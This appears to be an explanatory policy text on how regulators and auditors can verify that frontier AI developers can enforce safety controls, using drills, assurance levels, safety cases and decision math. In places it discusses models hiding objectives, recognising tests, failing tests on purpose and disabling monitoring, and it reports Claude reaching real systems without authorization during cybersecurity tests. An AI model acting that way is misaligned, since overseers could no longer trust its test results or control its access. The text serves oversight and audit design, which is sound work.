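The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. In a statement quoted by thezvi, OpenAI offers its outside assessors model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on the evaluation. That access suits questions about how models behave. To check the withdrawal claim, an auditor mostly needs incident logs, duty rosters, contact with the cloud partners and permission to run a drill. Because the auditor doesn't need the model's weights, this audit carries less risk of a damaging leak than many others.

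The auditor should choose whom to interview. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can choose which staff its assessors speak to. If a company chose the interviewees for the withdrawal claim, it would probably send the manager who wrote the procedure, but the auditor would learn more from the engineer who was on duty last Christmas. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

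Even well-chosen interviewees may hold back. Homewood and colleagues mention fear of retaliation, loyalty to colleagues, and pay that depends on the company's success. Private interviews and whistleblower protection help, as does asking for facts the auditor can check, such as who was on duty on a certain night, instead of opinions about whether the company takes safety seriously.

The auditor and the developer need to agree on the terms of the audit before the work starts. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has protocols for the scope of the work, on-site access, disputes, staff discussions and publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the auditor draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

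Few organizations have all the skills for this work. Homewood and colleagues rate AI evaluation groups such as METR highly for their knowledge of frontier models, but say these groups have no experience of compliance reviews. They give the big accounting firms the opposite ratings. A joint team could cover both areas if one lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole result.

### Running an unannounced drill

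A drill tests in one exercise whether staff notice a problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision. The auditor agrees on the drill's safety limits with one or two senior people at the company but doesn't tell them the date. At a randomly chosen hour, the auditor sends a realistic but fake report through an ordinary channel, such as the company's public address for safety concerns. The staff who receive it don't know it is a drill. The auditor records when someone reads the report, when it reaches a person with authority, and when that person orders the model's withdrawal. At the last step, the senior people who know about the drill tell the engineers to cut off all access to a test copy of the model, so that no real customer loses service.

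The random hour matters because an unable developer might meet the deadline only when its full team is at work. If that is 60 hours a week, the developer would pass any drill scheduled for a weekday morning but only 36% of drills held at random hours, so f is 0.36. Requiring three passes at random hours instead of one lowers f to about 0.05. If an able developer meets the deadline 97% of the time, the same requirement lowers s only from 0.97 to 0.91.

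By contrast, if developers were offered a second chance after a failed drill, nearly every able developer would pass, but so would 59% of developers that can act only in working hours. This makes offering a second chance a bad choice when L is much larger than B.

If the auditor runs drills every week, staff may start to treat real alarms as drills. Drills also test a developer's ability to enforce its controls much better than its willingness. Nobody loses revenue when engineers switch off a test copy, so an executive who approves a withdrawal within ten minutes in a drill might argue for two days about a real one.

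### Recording what the audit did not test

After three passes, the auditor still doesn't know whether the company could shut off the model for all its customers at once, whether it could handle two emergencies on the same night, or whether the company's own monitoring would have produced the evidence that the fake report supplied. The audit report should list these gaps. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state in every report its scope, what they left out and why, and how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

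Some evaluators have started to disclose the scope and limits of their assessments. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes what its staff plan to assess, what they expect to publish and the conditions they will work under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. According to the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo's reports will include the questions it couldn't assess and can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. A regulator should insist on the same terms, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether the auditor found no problem with a control or never looked at it.

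### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions, a few internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
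| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, test logs, incident and decision records, staff in several departments | Negligence, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years | All models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
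| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level was achievable. They expected the second to be possible by mid-2026, and the third and fourth in 2027 at the earliest, if investment began soon. They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

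A first-level audit isn't enough for a regulator that wants to know whether a developer can enforce its safety controls. Auditors at this level accept most of what the company says, so they can't tell whether a developer with good rules on paper can enforce them in practice. A second-level audit should identify most developers that wrongly believe they can enforce their controls, since they have no reason to hide anything. A third-level audit may be needed for a developer that knows it can't and tries to conceal this.

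A regulator can require individual measures from a higher level without adopting the whole level. Brundage and colleagues list regular unannounced inspections only at the fourth level, alongside hardware checks that nobody can yet do well. But a surprise drill of one control doesn't require those hardware checks, so an auditor could add it to a second-level audit.

The label should depend on access as well as time, because an auditor who can speak only to staff the company has selected will find it hard to learn how practice differs from policy. Judged by length alone, Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would fit the first level and Apollo Research's four months would fit the second.

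In the earlier example, where each week of waiting loses 0.2, an audit that delayed a launch by four months would lose about 3.4. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing practices that change slowly, such as governance and incident response, once or twice a year, and using shorter reviews for new releases. The auditor could therefore check authority and staffing and run the drills before a model is ready. At launch, it would only have to check what had changed.

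### Organizing the evidence in a safety case

The auditor now has logs, interview notes, drill times and test results, which bear on different parts of the claim. A safety case can connect them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The nuclear and aviation industries already use them. The developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a regulator or board uses it to decide whether the system is safe enough to deploy.

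A safety case has four parts. The objective defines "safe enough". Buhl and colleagues give the example of a chance of less than one in 10 million per year that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The arguments explain why the system meets the objective, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the arguments hold, such as for one model with certain safeguards. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the arguments show otherwise.

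The withdrawal promise would be one branch of such an argument. The developer might argue that its filters stop nearly all dangerous requests, and that if one gets through, it can withdraw the model before much harm follows. Withdrawing the model in time depends on noticing the failure, deciding to act, and carrying out the withdrawal, and each step needs its own evidence. If drills show that withdrawal takes nine hours instead of four, the reviewer can see which other claims are in doubt. Nine hours may be soon enough if the harm builds up over weeks, but even four hours would be too slow if an attacker needs only one hour with the model.

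The auditor can also use this to decide what to skip, since a promise that no argument depends on isn't worth testing with a surprise drill.

Critics say that safety cases can create false assurance, because a convincing one is hard to write and hard to review properly. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this, and say there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. Developers also write their own safety cases, so a case about a developer's ability to enforce its controls will leave out any gaps the developer has overlooked. Before reading the developer's argument, the auditor should make its own list of what has to go right, then compare the two.

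### What behavioral tests can't show

Behavioral tests measure what a model does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governments now want proof of things such tests can't establish, including that a model has no hidden objectives and won't deceive its overseers. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as one that never had it. Both pass equally often, so the audit's s equals its f, and the test provides no evidence about hidden objectives.

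Seth and Sankarapu compiled 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks and studied seven closely. In all seven, the access that outside evaluators can normally get is not enough to verify all the required claims. Their coding involves judgment, and they checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text, but the main argument doesn't depend on the count.

Critics reply that better tests, combined with a safety case, can still put useful limits on the risk, as they do in aviation. The disagreement is about how reliably a model can hide an objective. If a model hid one 99% of the time, independently in each test, it would get through 300 tests undetected only about 5% of the time, so testing would usually catch it. But if the model can recognize tests in general, the results aren't independent, and running more tests adds little. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models distinguished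 tests from real use, so a regulator can't assume that test results are independent.

Seth and Sankarapu also want evaluators to examine the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, simple classifiers applied to this activity caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. Outside evaluators rarely get the access this requires, and a developer might train a model to pass the classifier without making it honest. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are too immature to be sufficient on their own, and propose voluntary trials that combine three kinds of internal evidence.

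This argument doesn't undermine most claims about a developer's ability to enforce its controls. Whether the company can cut off a model in four hours, keep out unauthorized users or reach a deputy at night depends on people and ordinary software. Seth and Sankarapu also consider behavioral tests good enough to show that a model has a certain ability or that a safeguard meets a specified standard, such as blocking 99% of a known type of attack.

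The argument does affect claims that depend on what a model might be hiding. Behavioral tests alone can't prove that a developer's agents would never try to disable their monitoring, or that a model that failed a test of dangerous abilities didn't fail on purpose. The argument also partly affects the withdrawal promise. The auditor can test whether the developer would notice a user misusing the model. But if the danger is a model that conceals its own behavior, a successful drill shows only that the developer can act once somebody has discovered the behavior.

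Both people and models can behave differently during a test. The auditor can address this with people by not telling them about the test, but it is much harder to hide a test from a model that has learned what tests look like.

### How audits go wrong

An auditor can make the mistake of checking documents instead of practice. Homewood and colleagues give a sample checklist with yes-or-no items, such as whether two team members are designated to monitor the safety case. An auditor could answer yes from a staff list, even if neither person knew about the job. If seven in ten developers that can't enforce their controls have their paperwork in order, an audit of paperwork alone has an f of 0.7. Checking only paperwork also lowers s, because it fails a small company whose engineers all know how to shut off the model but have never written down the steps.

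Staged demonstrations mainly raise f, the chance that a developer unable to enforce its controls passes the audit. A company that knows the date of a drill can put its best people on duty, and one that knows the interview questions can rehearse the answers. Unannounced tests slightly lower s, the chance that a capable developer passes, because even a capable developer sometimes performs badly.

Too narrow a scope also raises f, because an audit can be right about the part it examined but wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor might examine only the flagship product and miss weaker safeguards in a version customized for one large client, or find the public interface secure while the systems that store the model's weights are exposed. Parts that are safe individually might also be unsafe in combination.

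Suppose an unable developer has a gap on one of four routes to its model, and the auditor tests only three. Even if the auditor catches 90% of the gaps on those three, f is about 0.33 instead of 0.10, which raises the bottom of the audit window from 0.61 to about 0.82.

An audit can also be too broad. If the auditor tests 40 controls, wrongly faults each working one 1% of the time, and fails the developer for any fault, a developer whose controls all work passes only 67% of the time (s = 0.67). The auditor can reduce these errors by failing a developer only for faults that undermine the safety case's argument.

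The last problem is that the company may change after the audit. A developer can adjust filters, give a model new tools or add a reseller within days, and the deputy who did well in the drill may resign. Suppose 85 developers out of 100 are able when the imperfect audit takes place, and a later change breaks the control at 5% of those 85 before launch. About 19 developers are then unable on launch day, and about 5 of them have passed the audit, so f rises from 0.10 to about 0.28. If a developer fails the audit and then closes the gap but isn't retested, it becomes an able developer with a failing result, which lowers s.

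In a second-level audit, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor use statistical signatures to check that customers get the same model it tested. This is still difficult, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the verification of changing systems and verifiable audits among the field's unsolved technical problems. Brundage and colleagues also want each result to state the conditions it depends on and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. For the withdrawal claim, the auditor should run a new drill whenever the developer adds a way to access the model, changes how it shuts the model off, or replaces the people who can order the shutdown.

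## Turning the findings into a decision

After an audit, the regulator should combine the result with its prior probability that the developer is able to enforce its controls. If that prior is 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, the regulator would block without an audit, because approving is better only above 0.90. In the running example's imperfect audit, a pass multiplies the odds by nine, to 36 to 1, or a probability of about 0.97. The regulator should then approve, and can expect society to gain 7.3. A failure is nine times as likely at an unable developer as at an able one, so it cuts the odds to 4 to 9, or a probability of about 0.31, and the regulator should block.

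If the estimate starts at 0.80, the regulator should not repeat the audit after either result. A pass puts the developer just above the top of the audit window. After a failure, passing a second audit would only return the estimate to 0.80, where the regulator should still block deployment. The developer would have to pass two more audits to avoid a block, and the roughly one-in-four chance of that is too small to justify the cost. A second audit may still be a fair way to decide whether the developer has to pay a fine.

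A second, more accurate audit could be worth buying, because the first may have failed an able developer by mistake. At 0.31, a perfect audit is worth 3.1 before subtracting its cost.

### Two audits with the same blind spot

A second audit adds most when its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose a regulator starts with a 0.50 probability that a developer can enforce its controls, a level at which a single imperfect audit isn't worth its cost. The regulator plans two audits, runs the second only if the developer passes the first, and approves only after two passes. If the audits' errors are independent, a developer that can't enforce its controls passes both 1% of the time. Two passes then raise the probability to 0.99, and the plan is worth 0.6 after costs.

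Now suppose that 8% of unable developers have a gap that neither auditor checks, such as a cloud reseller missing from both auditors' lists, so they always pass both audits. Each audit alone still has a false pass rate of 0.1, but an unable developer now passes both about 8% of the time. The first pass raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.90, and the second raises it only to 0.91. The plan that was worth 0.6 now loses 2.6.

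Tests of a model's behavior can share a weakness too. In a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the alignment assessment. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Hiring a second team to run similar tests wouldn't help much, because the model might recognize those too.

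Looking in a different place can turn up incidents that an earlier search missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Anthropic's scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The scan found three cases of unauthorized access to real systems, but it relied on an AI agent's search, which missed some relevant transcripts. Staff came across the missed transcripts in August while assembling material for METR and found a fourth incident in them.

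Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This wider search is much better evidence than repeating the first one would have been. But it still relied on Claude's judgment, so it could miss any kind of incident that Claude doesn't recognize.

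A regulator that pays for a second audit should choose an auditor that uses different methods and writes its own list of what to check without seeing the first auditor's.

### Inconclusive results

Some audits end without an answer because logs are missing, the developer withheld something, or the evidence fits more than one explanation. The regulator should ask how much more often an audit would end this way at a developer that can't enforce its safety controls than at one that can.

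If an inconclusive result is equally likely at able and unable developers, an estimate of 0.80 doesn't change. If it is twice as likely at an unable developer, the estimate falls to 0.67. The regulator shouldn't approve at either figure, but both are inside the audit window, so another audit is worth paying for if it can avoid whatever made the first inconclusive. If an inconclusive result is three times as likely at an unable developer, the estimate falls to 0.57 and the regulator should block.

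Treating an inconclusive audit as a pass can be worse than not auditing at all. Suppose audits are inconclusive for 10% of developers who can enforce their controls and 30% of those who can't, and the remaining audits have the usual error rates. If the regulator approves everyone who doesn't fail, 37% of the developers who can't enforce their controls will be approved. For a developer at 0.80, society would then be 1.4 worse off than if the regulator had blocked deployment without an audit. The rule would also give developers an incentive to lose their logs rather than hand them over.

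A regulator can still approve deployment after an inconclusive audit if it was already confident enough to approve without one. It should state this reason, so that nobody later cites the audit as evidence that the developer can enforce its safety controls.

Ambiguous evidence doesn't always count against the developer, since an able developer could easily be unsure how to interpret its own evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

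Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This makes the result harder for the public to check, though not for METR, which had seen the evidence. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but it doesn't apply to showing them to a regulator.

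An auditor may also find that a developer hasn't proved its claim, without finding that the claim is false. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was "very low". Anthropic planned changes, and METR wrote an updated review. A regulator can respond to such a finding by naming the missing evidence and setting a deadline for it, with the deployment on hold in the meantime.

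### Options between approval and refusal

An audit report usually says which controls worked and which didn't, so the regulator can often do better than a plain yes or no.

| What the audit finds | Decision it supports |
|---|---|
| The controls worked on every route and under realistic conditions | Full approval |
| The controls worked for some uses but not others, and the developer can keep the model to the safe ones | Approval limited to those uses |
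| One control failed for a known reason that the developer can fix | Approval after the repair and a retest |
| The controls worked in tests but nobody has tried them at full scale, and the developer can withdraw the model quickly | Staged release |
| Several unrelated controls failed, or the developer misled the auditor | Refusal |

Limiting the uses of a model helps only if it reduces the possible loss by a larger proportion than the benefit. If the regulator allows a tenth of the normal release, and B and L both fall to a tenth, approving and blocking are still equally good at an estimate of 0.90. If a failed audit leaves the estimate at 0.31, the possible loss from the permitted uses must be less than four-ninths of their benefit. For uses with a benefit of 4, the possible loss could be no more than about 1.8.

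The developer also has to be able to enforce the limit. In June 2026, Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 to a named set of US organizations, but it couldn't have kept to an approval that covered only US citizens.

Approval after repairs suits a gap like the one described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but they didn't run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Running them on those chats would close the gap. A regulator should also ask why the gap lasted eleven months and require a check that would reveal any future gap sooner.

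A second audit can be worthwhile after a repair even if repeating the audit without one was not. Suppose a repair has an 80% chance of turning an unable developer into an able one. The estimate then rises from 0.31 to 0.86, which is still too low for approval but well inside the audit window. Passing the retest would raise it to 0.98. With these numbers, a retest is worthwhile if the repair has more than about a 44% chance of working. The regulator shouldn't approve based only on the developer's claim that it has fixed the problem.

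If the estimate is below 0.90, even a small first stage of a staged release has an expected net loss. At 0.85, a first stage with a twentieth of the usual benefit and loss has an expected net loss of 0.25. That stage is worthwhile only if the regulator learns enough from it to make a better decision about the rest of the release.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a voluntary staged release in a reply reproduced by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to a limited set of partners until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards. A regulator should specify in the initial approval which improvements must come before a wider release and what would send the developer back a stage. Otherwise commercial pressure will tend to push the developer from each stage to the next.

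### How long a pass lasts

A developer that was able on the day of the audit may not stay able. Suppose an able developer has a 1% chance each month of losing its ability, and an unable one never gains it. The estimate after *n* months is then

0.97 × 0.99ⁿ,

which falls to 0.90 in about eight months. At a 2% monthly chance, it takes about four. A pass also runs out sooner for developers that started with a lower prior. One that started at 0.65 reaches 0.94 with a pass and is back at 0.90 in less than five months.

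The regulator should act before the estimate reaches 0.90, because that is where it is least sure what to do. How much earlier depends on the stakes. If the developer launches a new model with the full benefit of 10 and a possible loss of 90, the estimate returns to the audit window after a little over a month. Two months after the pass, a new full audit would be worth 0.8 more than its cost. A shorter check of what has changed might be worth even more.

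For a model already on sale, suppose the loss of 90 would build up evenly over a year, at 7.5 a month. Auditing every *n* months costs 2/*n* a month, and the expected harm from ability lost since the last audit averages about 0.01 × 7.5 × *n*/2 a month. If we ignore audit errors, the sum of the two is lowest with an audit about every seven months. Under these assumptions, the yearly audits that Illinois will require are too far apart, since the estimate would fall to 0.86 before the next audit.

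Anthropic's policy is to publish a risk report every three to six months, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than a single assessment of each model at release. Brundage and colleagues would add reviews after serious incidents and continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as software settings.

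Several events should bring the next audit forward:

- A new model may depend on controls that the auditor never examined, in which case the old pass says little about them. It may also raise the stakes. If L doubles to 180, approving and blocking tie at 0.95, and the pass runs out in less than three months instead of eight.
- A faster release schedule gives the developer more chances to break something. If each release has a 2% chance of breaking a control, moving from one release every two months to one a month cuts the life of a pass from about eight months to four.
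- Departures can use up several months at once. If losing the two people who know how to shut a model off has a 5% chance of leaving the developer unable to do it, the estimate drops from 0.97 to 0.92, and the pass has less than three months left.

The developer should have to report these events, because the regulator may not hear of them otherwise.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment risk

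A favorable finding can be correct and still provide little evidence that a developer can enforce its controls. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment means AI systems acting on goals their developers didn't intend. The report covered the period to July 15, a month before publication, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

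Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed that assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

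The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR staff got employee-like access to the company. Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything, but it redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and didn't change its conclusions.

In the running example's terms, the main finding is that L is small. It isn't evidence that p, the chance that the developer can enforce its controls, is high, because a weak model does about as little harm whether or not its developer can enforce them. Suppose the regulator estimates p at 0.40. If L is only 5, approving and blocking are equally good at p = 0.33, so the regulator should approve. If a more capable model raises L to 90, that break-even point rises to 0.90, and the regulator should block the same developer even though its staff and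 controls haven't changed.

In its own argument, Anthropic also relied more on its models being aligned than on its safeguards to rule out the worst case, where a model is misaligned in nearly every situation and nobody knows it. Anthropic called such misalignment very unlikely, but thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in this way.

The review did contain some unfavorable evidence about Anthropic's ability to enforce its controls. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If such examples were twice as likely at a developer that can't monitor its models properly as at one that can, they would lower a regulator's probability that the developer can from 0.80 to 0.67. So a regulator could accept the review's rating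 of low risk and still become less confident in the developer's controls after reading it.

A regulator also has to check what an evaluation was designed to measure. In September, METR (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 could do AI research, and stated that the work wasn't meant to verify compliance with thresholds in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment. Treating a result like that as an audit of the company would be a mistake, however good the testing was.

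A finding that depends on the models' limited capabilities stops being valid as the models improve, even if nothing changes in the developer's safety teams. By the time the October review appeared, Anthropic had newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that an internal model known as Model 3 finished training in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. It also reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and at that rate, improvement that used to take eight months takes about four.

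It would be safer for the finding to expire at named test scores or abilities than on a calendar date, because Anthropic lists sudden changes in capability among the limitations of its assessment. The developer's models may still pass the limit before anyone notices. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

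Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a reply to the October review. In his response to METR's November report on the pace of research, McCandlish said that many of its conclusions matched his own, and promised new steps to strengthen safety and security. A regulator couldn't count those steps as evidence that Anthropic can enforce its safety controls until someone had checked that the steps worked.

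A regulator with only the October review as evidence could reasonably let the models covered by that review stay in use. For more capable models, it should order an audit of Anthropic's monitoring and have it finished before the company relies on that monitoring to contain a model that could do catastrophic harm.
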